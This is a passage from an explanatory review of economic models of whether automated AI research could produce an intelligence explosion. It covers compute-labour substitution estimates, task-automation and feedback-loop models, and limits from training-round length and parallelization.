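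Suppose compute stays at 1, ρ is −0.2 and labour grows tenfold. Then *L*^ρ is 10^−0.2, or 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is about 0.815, and raising that to the power of −5 gives 2.8, so ten times the labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast. A thousand times the labour makes it about 10 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit of (½)^−5, or 32.

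| ρ | σ | Speed with 2x labour | With 10x | With 1,000x | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 330 | No ceiling |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI based the sceptical argument on an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing at about 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Epoch AI concluded that complementarity this strong would end a software-driven explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson cites other economic estimates of ρ that range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings between about 2 and 100.

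A ceiling on speed also limits how far software can improve before progress slows. If *Y* replaces labour in the equation for diminishing returns, the growth rate of software is proportional to *Y*^λ / *A*^β. Since *Y* cannot exceed 2^(1/|ρ|), software can double at most *r*/|ρ| times before its growth falls back to today's rate. With an *r* of 1.4 and a ρ of −0.4, that is three and a half doublings, or an 11-fold improvement, which is close to Epoch AI's conclusion. With a ρ of −0.2, it is seven doublings, or about 130-fold. This calculation assumes that experiments never come to need less computing, an assumption Davidson disputes.

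Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for an explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, compute stops mattering in the long run and *r* only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but a fixed stock of chips still slows progress, and *r* multiplied by labour's share of the research input has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a two-thirds share for compute, which cuts all its estimates of *r* by a factor of three and puts them below the threshold. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

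### Estimates from four AI companies

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. A company that wants a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will shift towards whichever input becomes cheaper, and it will shift further if one input easily replaces the other. In their model:

ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

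If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If they don't change the amount of compute per employee, σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Eleven are from DeepMind and most of the rest are from OpenAI, with a few from Anthropic and DeepSeek. They take staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database, and base compute prices on the cost of renting chips in the cloud. They take wages from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. To allow for lasting differences between the companies, they compare each company only with itself over time.

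The baseline model gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies responded by spending a larger share of their research budgets on it. If compute and labour were complements, that share would have fallen, because companies would have needed more staff to use the extra compute.

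However, the baseline model treats an experiment of a given size as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. If researchers can only learn from experiments close in size to the largest training runs, what matters is how many of those a company can afford. Whitfill and Wu define this number as:

*E* = *x* × research compute / training compute

The factor *x* accounts for the use of smaller experiments. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest training run, *x* is 1,000. Better algorithms do not raise *E*, because they make research compute and training compute more effective in the same proportion.

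In this frontier-experiment model, σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The result reverses because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. A frontier-sized experiment therefore became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests they could not replace experiments with staff.

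Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either model. The baseline has somewhat better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct.

### Weaknesses in the data

The largest weakness is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu had only one source for it, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. An error of a constant factor would not affect the estimates, but both could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

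Research compute in the data is calculated as one third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments never changes. This weakens the frontier-experiment model most. Once that model holds training compute constant, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate near zero therefore comes from how staff numbers moved with prices, and the data include no direct observation of a company trading experiments for researchers.

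The baseline result is also less secure than its standard error suggests. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the estimate of σ to 1.49 (standard error 0.67), and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones, but 0.89 is below the threshold, so compute and labour would be complements and progress would have a ceiling. When they used local wages to reduce bias from other changes in the industry, the estimates for the two models were 2.77 and 0.13.

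Headcounts include product and operations staff and don't adjust for differences in ability. The data also end before AI did much of the research, so they include nothing like a sudden influx of cheap, fast researchers. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive.

### Why AI research might differ from a factory

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust the economic estimates. The estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it many thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show that labour and capital can replace each other more easily. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms take time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise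 their work in days or weeks.

The estimates also count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times, which is roughly the maximum speed-up from unlimited labour if ρ is −0.4. If that guess is right, the figure from manufacturing is probably too pessimistic, but eight people's guesses are weak evidence.

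Davidson talked to researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, and concluded that a ceiling on the speed-up below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Mainly on this basis, Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a thousand times the labour makes progress between 10 and 32 times as fast, so a shortage of compute matters little at first. With 100,000 times the labour, the range widens to between 20 and 316. However, the formula adds little evidence, because Davidson chose ρ to fit a judgement about plausible speeds.

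Davidson also argues that AI can improve by several routes, such as better tools for agents or better training data, and that an explosion needs only one route that requires little compute. Finding such a route is more likely if there are many to try, but it would also have to offer enough room for improvement on its own. Overall, Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

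### Cheaper experiments

When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Davidson considers this a serious problem for the sceptics, who assume that one input stays fixed. If software progress doubled the numbers of both AI researchers and experiments, research effort would double whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration would again be that *r* exceeds 1.

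Whether this works depends on which experiments researchers need. As Chan and colleagues note, better algorithms reduce the computing needed for research and for training in the same proportion. If a company uses the savings to train a more capable model, and its experiments have to grow with the model, it can't run any more of them than before. It could instead pause improvements to its largest model and use the savings to run more experiments and more AI researchers. This would be closer to what Ord calls an efficiency explosion than to rapidly growing intelligence. A method that only reduced the computing needed to run finished models would add AI researchers, which are finished models, but few experiments, since most of those involve training.

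Davidson also argues that if algorithmic progress depended on frontier-sized experiments as heavily as the sceptics suggest, it should already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago, yet progress has not obviously slowed. This is good evidence against a σ of zero for frontier experiments, since progress would then have fallen along with their number. It is weaker evidence against moderate complementarity, because growth in staff could have made up for part of the loss. Some of the measured progress also came from larger training runs rather than new ideas, so the discovery of ideas may have slowed unnoticed.

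### Learning from small runs

Researchers could also get around the shortage by testing ideas on much smaller models. In the frontier-experiment model, however, this helps only if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs, so that they can learn as much from an ever smaller fraction of the largest training run. Researchers already extrapolate, but doing so from a fixed fraction of the largest run changes neither the estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion.

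*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence that small experiments can produce important ideas. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute went into the experiments in the paper behind each one. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing these can require many chips at once.

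For the other three quarters, the compute behind each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate at which the largest training runs grow. If that comparison is fair, innovations have needed a shrinking fraction of the compute for a frontier training run, contrary to the assumption behind the low estimate of σ. But Barnett counted only published experiments. The count omits failed attempts, later tests at full scale, and unpublished work at the leading companies, and these could account for most of the compute.

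The transformer supports both sides of the argument. According to Barnett, the experiments in the paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and every model trained on a single machine with eight chips. Yet much of the transformer's advantage over older networks appeared only in far larger training runs. Small experiments were enough to find the idea and show its promise, but not to show how valuable it would become.

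Researchers have also drawn wrong conclusions from small runs. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used such runs to work out how developers should divide additional compute between making models larger and training them on more data. Gundlach and colleagues explain that later work found the recommendation wrong, partly because the models tested were so small. The original rule and its replacement are similarly efficient at the scale of the 2020 experiments but diverge at larger scales, so more experiments of the same size would have revealed little of the error. Better theory might have revealed more, and a large AI workforce could perhaps develop it.

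Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed. They think the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but say it is unclear whether experiments must grow this way.

### Choosing better experiments

A better researcher can learn more from the same compute by choosing experiments well. In a small example from *PrimeScientist* (2026), an AI research system that spent more effort on planning than another system, AutoResearch, got comparable or better results on six tasks with 112 research attempts instead of 158. Fewer attempts do not necessarily mean less compute, but if compute fell in proportion, the saving would be equivalent to having 1.4 times as much.

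That is a modest gain for current systems, and there is no reason to think planning cannot achieve more. Tests such as *TasteVal* (2026), which gives an AI researcher 40 hours on a single chip and scores the result, now measure planning skill directly. But better choices would have to replace most experiments, rather than a third of them, before a thousandfold increase in labour could have a roughly proportional effect.

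### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the low-substitution formula fits the history of AI badly. Greenblatt estimates that compute for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current boom, while human research labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If compute and labour were strong complements, labour should have become a severe bottleneck because it grew so much more slowly.

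The formula supports this. If ρ were −0.4 and compute and labour were in balance today, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 2%. If the balance had held in 2012, extra chips would barely speed up progress now. Neither seems true. Strong complementarity also implies that companies should spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but that share has risen. This last point is persuasive, but it relies on the same spending pattern as Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate, so it is not independent evidence for substitution.

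Davidson accepted the argument for raw compute and saw it as another reason to think ρ is above −0.2. The argument is much weaker if the input is the number of frontier experiments instead. That number has changed little over the decade, and Davidson guesses that labour has grown only about tenfold after allowing for less able recruits and duplicated work. Because the ratio of labour to experiments has changed so little, both inputs could have remained useful even if ρ were −0.4. The rising price of a frontier experiment would also explain why companies keep spending more on compute.

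Greenblatt's other objection is a thought experiment about a company with all of OpenAI's computers, but whose staff think a tenth as fast and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt expects this company to progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. It would then be a strange coincidence if the benefit of faster and better researchers ran out at just the level OpenAI has reached.

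Davidson thinks this is probably the strongest argument against the frontier-experiment version, though not a decisive one. Complementarity implies that cutting labour slows progress more than adding labour speeds it up. At a ρ of −1, a tenth of the labour makes progress 5.5 times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 1.8 times faster. The coincidence is also less strange than it sounds, because researchers at AI companies say they want more compute, which suggests that a shortage is already holding them back. Greenblatt allows that a different formula might fit, in which more compute always helps but the benefit of extra labour has a limit. That formula would support the sceptics' conclusion without the historical problem, but nobody has estimated it.

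### What would settle it

Records of how much compute AI agents choose to use cannot show whether more research effort can make up for a shortage of computing. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs, even when the agent and the model were the same. *Scientist World* (2026) found almost no relationship between the chip-hours that AI research agents used and their scores. Neither study assigned the amount of compute at random, and an agent may run for longer because its work is going well.

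The randomised trial that Ho and Whitfill propose would avoid this problem, but it would vary only compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies also randomise the amount of labour, separately from compute. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

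Asking managers about the effect of doubling each input would show how much each matters today but very little about σ. As σ falls from 2.58 to 0.5, the benefit of twice the labour only falls from 1.47x to 1.33x, a difference that no survey of managers could reliably detect. With ten times the labour, the benefit falls from 4.6x to 1.8x, and with a hundred times, from about 35x to 2x. AI labour is therefore useful for more than saving money, since a company could give one team a hundred times as much of it as another, and a difference that large would help to measure σ.

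To distinguish the baseline model from the frontier-experiment model, a trial would also have to limit the size of the largest experiment separately from total compute. The company would then test the teams' methods in large training runs. If teams with many small experiments did as well as teams with a few large ones, that would favour the baseline model. A short trial could still underestimate how well labour replaces compute, because teams would have little time to change how they work.

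Without running any trial, companies could publish how their experiment compute has grown relative to the compute used in their largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that this ratio stayed constant. If it has fallen steeply at the leading companies while they kept finding new methods at the same rate, researchers depend less on frontier-sized experiments than the low estimate of σ implies.

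## What happens while some research tasks still need people

The arguments over diminishing returns and experiments mostly assume that AI already does all AI research. Until it does, people do some of the work, and their pace can limit the rest. If AI systems could write and run every experiment overnight, but only people could judge which results to trust, adding more AI systems would soon stop helping.

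### More tasks, or the same tasks for less

Tadepalli models this period by separating capability from efficiency. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much useful work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

Tadepalli's definition of efficiency includes quality. If a model that can already write code starts writing better code at the same cost, the definition counts it as more efficient, though most people would call it more capable. This treats one excellent piece of work as equivalent to several adequate ones.

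Tadepalli accepts that simplification for a single task but not for research as a whole. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. But in Tadepalli's model, extra AI systems add nothing to a task that none of them can do.

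### Two limits on research output

The model describes a company with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running AI systems. The company divides both among its research tasks so as to get the most research done. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution that Tadepalli sets at 0.61. (This is the elasticity between different research tasks, not between researchers and experiments.)

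Tadepalli's formula gives the following research output, where 1 is what the people would produce alone:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10x the human staff | 100x | 1,000x | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

In each row, efficiency improves while capability stays the same. When AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output only to 5.9, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the ceiling on output is 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)). With σ at 0.61, the exponent 1/(1 − σ) is about 2.6, within the range of 1 to 3 that Davidson used in 2023.

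Each column shows capability improving while efficiency stays constant. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% does not increase research output, because it only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. The company still cannot get more research than eleven human workforces would produce, one of them human and the other ten supplied by AI.

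### The two conditions

Capability and efficiency both depend on the general level of AI technology, *A*. When *A* rises by 1%, AI labour per unit of compute rises by η% (eta), and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ% (mu). Raising *A* takes research, with the same two kinds of diminishing returns as before, λ and β. Progress keeps accelerating in the long run only if both of these numbers are above 1:

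efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency returns are *r*, measured for running AI rather than training it. The capability returns are the number of times the human-imposed ceiling doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Long-run growth depends on the lower of the two numbers, so a very high value for one cannot make up for a value below 1 for the other.

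In this model, the human share of research shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Progress can still run away, because the ceiling that the remaining human work puts on research speed rises without limit as that share falls. Sceptics who rely on Amdahl's law would be right if the share stopped shrinking or shrank too slowly. How fast AI is taking over research therefore matters more than when it will finish, and people can try to measure that speed now.

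### What recent progress implies

Each of the two returns is a ratio of growth rates, like the simple estimates of *r*. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92/0.86, so the efficiency returns are 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The 2.5-fold figure combines four estimates, only one of which measures the right quantity. That estimate, about 3.2-fold a year, comes from the falling price of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. Used alone, it would put the returns at 1.36. But it covers only a few openly available models over a short period, so Tadepalli averaged it with three estimates of training efficiency.

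Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks marked by whether AI can do them. Tadepalli instead uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and leaves out the rest, which came from larger training runs.

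The calculation also depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. Judging by the tasks in METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The calculation gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

METR chose its tasks to test AI models, and AI researchers may divide their time quite differently. The result can still hold under some pessimistic assumptions about this. The capability returns stay between 1.3 and 1.4 at the lowest value Tadepalli considers for how quickly a longer horizon automates work, or if no research task can substitute for another at all. If both are true, the returns fall below 1, to about 0.5.

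More seriously, the method ranks tasks only by length. If an expert takes ten minutes to judge whether a surprising result is worth pursuing, the model treats that judgement as something automated long ago. The method also assumes a fixed list of tasks. If progress keeps creating new work for people, as in the "expanding pie" view of automation, the human share will shrink more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

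To account for uncertainty in the inputs, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different values:

| Which returns exceed 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli chose the ranges to span the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different figure, so the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations is more robust.

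Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a simulation ends in an explosion. Learning all five other inputs would remove 24%, and the rest comes from interactions between efficiency and those inputs. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so better data could greatly change the estimated chance of an explosion.

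Some of these explosions might accelerate too slowly to compress years of progress into months. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of total research effort eventually makes technology grow only about 5% faster. Tadepalli's simulations leave out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so they test only whether AI labour can replace human labour quickly enough.

### Two feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues start from a simpler picture with two feedback loops. In the *self-feedback loop*, today's algorithms affect how easily researchers find the next ones. In the *core loop*, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

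They describe each link with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength. With no growth in people or compute, algorithmic progress accelerates if:

(algorithms → new algorithms) + (algorithms → capabilities) × (capabilities → new algorithms) > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured relative to current efficiency. Once efficiency has doubled, the next doubling is twice as large, so research has to move twice as fast to keep the same growth rate. If the loops add up to 0.8, research moves only 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast, so growth slows.

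Shortages can weaken either link in the core loop. The link from capabilities to new algorithms weakens if AI lacks something like research taste and too few people can supply it, if every idea needs testing and experiment compute is scarce, or if a company lacks the inference compute to run enough copies of its best model. The link from algorithms to capabilities weakens if a company runs short of good training data, or if its new algorithms work only in training runs larger than it can afford. In an extreme case of the last problem, a company could keep inventing better algorithms while its models stopped improving.

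AI may also help with only part of the work. If two steps in training a model use the same amount of compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls by about half. It then stops falling until someone improves the other step. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs.

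### How close current systems are

Their threshold for a self-sustaining loop was a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

The estimate of 9% for the actual gain covers a longer period, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with AI, which is a gain of 9% a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

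They also suggest estimating the gain from spending by looking at the share of its budget that a company uses to run AI researchers. If the company spends its budget well, that share shows how much a little more AI labour would add to its research. Older estimates imply that one point on the index is equivalent to having 15–30% more AI systems. Reaching the threshold would then require AI labour to make up about half of all research spending at the top of that range, and practically all of it at the bottom, which would leave almost nothing for experiments.

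No company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. It may not stay low for long, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

The same estimates offer some support for the full-automation models' assumption that AI labour grows in proportion to training efficiency. Chan and colleagues call this assumption questionable. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which would be worth roughly two to four times as many AI researchers. However, the estimates come from separate studies of different tasks and older models.

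### When software and hardware improve each other

Both models hold the stock of chips fixed for their main results. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy where research in one field speeds up research in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

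Suppose that AI does all the research on software and on chips, that *r* is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, and that companies can install better chips immediately. When total research effort in both fields doubles, software becomes 1.6 times as efficient and chips 1.4 times as powerful. Neither gain alone would double the AI workforce, so progress in either field alone would slow down. But the two gains multiply, making the workforce 2.3 times as large, so the next doubling of research effort takes less time than the last.

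In this example the two values of *r* add, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. With more fields, the condition depends on a matrix that lists how strongly each field speeds up every other. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of its overall strength, is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use this result to add economic loops to their model. In these loops, higher output pays for data and for compute to train models, test ideas and run AI researchers.

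In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and only 5% of the research in other fields. The equations reach infinity within six years.

A rough calculation shows how such a small share could matter. Based on Bloom and colleagues' figures, *r* for chips is about 5. If AI did 5% of chip research, and tasks could substitute for one another moderately well (σ = 1), that would add 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, enough for software with an *r* of 0.8 to cross the threshold. The returns to thinking alone are probably lower, since the 5 also reflects spending on equipment.

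This route is slower than one through software alone, because only about three large data centres can be built one after another in six years. The condition is also the mathematical basis for Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which judged the software and chip loops more likely to sustain acceleration together than separately. The strength of the links remains uncertain.

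### Where the models disagree

| | Task model (Tadepalli) | Two-loop model (Cunningham) | Network model (Davidson, Halperin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can grow | AI's capability and efficiency | Algorithms and AI capabilities | Technology in every field, and the economy |
| What stays fixed | Researchers and chips | Researchers, chips and data | Shares of automation, in the six-year simulation |
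| Condition for acceleration | Two separate returns both above 1 | Combined strength of the loops above 1 | Combined strength of all links above 1 |
| Result | Explosion in 49% of simulations | Not self-sustaining yet, but strengthening | Infinity within six years of the assumed automation |

The results conflict less than they appear to because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop over the past two years, while Tadepalli's conditions concern the long run. In the task model, AI labour matters more as AI takes over more tasks. Increasing AI labour from 10 to 100 times the human staff raises output by a factor of 1.3 when AI can do half of the tasks, and by a factor of 6 when it can do 90%. A loop that is too weak to cause an explosion today could therefore still cause one later.

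Tadepalli and Cunningham's team disagree about how to count research inputs. Tadepalli counts staff, which grow 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also include compute and assume that total inputs grow threefold a year. Using their figure in the task model would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.84, and the share of simulations in which efficiency improves fast enough would fall from 56% to about a third. Which figure is better depends on how much of past progress came from extra experiments rather than extra people. The same question makes estimates of *r* so uncertain.

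The task and network models also differ over partial automation. If research tasks complement one another as strongly as Tadepalli assumes, AI that can do 5% of the tasks in a field can raise the field's output by at most 14%, however many AI systems work on them, so automating a fixed 5% could not sustain an explosion for long. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli has a similar requirement for AI capability.

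More chips would help meet the weaker of Tadepalli's two conditions, the one on efficiency. Efficiency matters in the task model because it increases the supply of AI labour, and a company can also increase that supply by running its AI systems on more chips. If efficiency improves a little too slowly, growth in computing could make up the difference. It could not make up for a shortfall in capability, because adding chips does not let AI do a task that still needs a person.

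## How long each round of improvement takes

Even if AI could do every research task, a company would still have to train, test and deploy each new model before the next round of research could benefit from it. Ord calls the time for one full cycle the *generation time*, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

The final training run takes up much of that time for a leading model. GPT-4's took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), and Chan and colleagues say runs can now take three months or more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes how companies first experiment at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Some of this work overlaps, because researchers can look for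 the next set of methods while a model trains. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user guesses from public information that five or six months separated two of OpenAI's recent rounds of pretraining.

Other loops run at very different speeds. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold of tools and instructions in seconds, while developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly because each changes only a small part of the system.

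### Growth without a vertical asymptote

In the standard equation for research progress, growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity at some date. Ord calls this *singular growth*, and shows that it is not the only way to grow faster than exponentially:

| Speed of progress (d*A*/d*t*) | How capability grows | Infinite in finite time? |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Exponentially, like e^*t* | No |
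| *A* log *A* | Doubly exponentially, like e^(e^*t*) | No |
| *A*² | Singularly, like 1/(*t** − *t*) | Yes, at time *t** |

Suppose progress has speed *f*(*A*) when capability is *A*. A small gain d*A* takes time d*A*/*f*(*A*), and the time needed for capability to become infinite is the sum of these steps, ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*). If *f*(*A*) is *A*² and capability starts at 1, the sum is 1, so capability becomes infinite after one unit of time. If *f*(*A*) is *A*, the time rises with log *A*, which has no limit, so capability never becomes infinite. The same is true if *f*(*A*) is *A* log *A*, although the time then rises with log(log *A*), which grows extremely slowly.

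All three rows assume that each improvement starts helping researchers immediately. Under that assumption, the middle row seems like an unusual case, because *A* raised to any power even slightly above 1 gives singular growth. When rounds take time, growth that is faster than exponential but not singular becomes the normal case.

### Why the rounds have to shrink

If every round takes four months, a company completes 15 rounds in five years. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so the total at any date is finite, no matter how quickly the gains grow. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

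For its capability to become infinite by a given date, the company would have to complete infinitely many rounds by then. Suppose the first round takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The rounds take 4, 3.2, 2.56 months and so on, which add up to 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months. Capability becomes infinite at 20 months whether it doubles in every round or rises by only one point.

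Shrinking towards zero is not enough if it happens too slowly. If the second round takes a half of four months, the third a third and the fourth a quarter, the lengths approach zero but their sum has no limit:

| Rounds completed | Months if every round takes four | Months if round *n* takes 4/*n* | Months if each round is 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 9.1 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 80 | 14.4 | 19.8 |
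| 100 | 400 | 20.7 | 20.0 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 29.9 | 20.0 |

Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if both the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and capability rises without limit. The table also shows that singular growth would be hard to recognise early, because the company whose rounds take 4/*n* months is ahead of the one whose growth is singular for the first 20 rounds.

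A falling *doubling time* can be misleading for a similar reason. If successive four-month rounds improve AI 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold, the doubling time drops from four months to two, then 1.3, then one. If this pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but growth never becomes infinite in a finite time because each round still takes four months.

### What the continuous equation leaves out

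The standard equation has no generation time. It assumes that a new method improves every AI researcher as soon as it is discovered, and so it implicitly assumes that feedback keeps getting faster. In the worked example by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling of software takes only about two weeks.

We can put the delay back by supposing that the AI researchers improve only once every three months, when a new model is ready. With the same values for diminishing returns and the same starting speed, the result is very different:

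| Time since full automation | Software improvement, instant feedback | Software improvement, new model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13x | 5x |
| 18 months | 1,900x | 18x |
| 24 months | Infinite since month 19 | 110x |
| 36 months | Infinite since month 19 | 290,000x |

The delay keeps growth from becoming infinite and slows it greatly in the second year, but does not prevent an intelligence explosion. By the third year, software improves 18-fold in a single three-month round, whereas at today's steady pace it would improve about 250-fold over all three years. The delay is therefore a much more serious problem for forecasts of an explosion within months than within a few years.

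On the path Ord thinks most plausible, progress starts at the speed of human research, accelerates as automation shortens the rounds, settles into a faster exponential once they can get no shorter, and eventually levels off near some limit on capability. If the rounds in the earlier example stopped shrinking at one month, they would reach that length after about 16 months. With a doubling in every round, AI would then improve 4,096-fold a year instead of 8-fold, because there would be 12 rounds a year instead of the initial three. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

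### A million copies or one faster researcher

In the standard equation, adding researchers always shortens a round of improvement, so a large enough workforce could finish any project in an afternoon. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

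Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls *parallelization technology*, meaning anything that helps to divide up research and recombine the results, such as an accurate simulator or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly this technology improves:

| Parallelization technology improves | Result, if the standard model predicts an explosion |
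|---|---|
| At least as fast as the research workforce grows | The explosion happens as predicted |
| More slowly than the workforce, but faster than technology in general | The explosion happens more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but does not keep accelerating |

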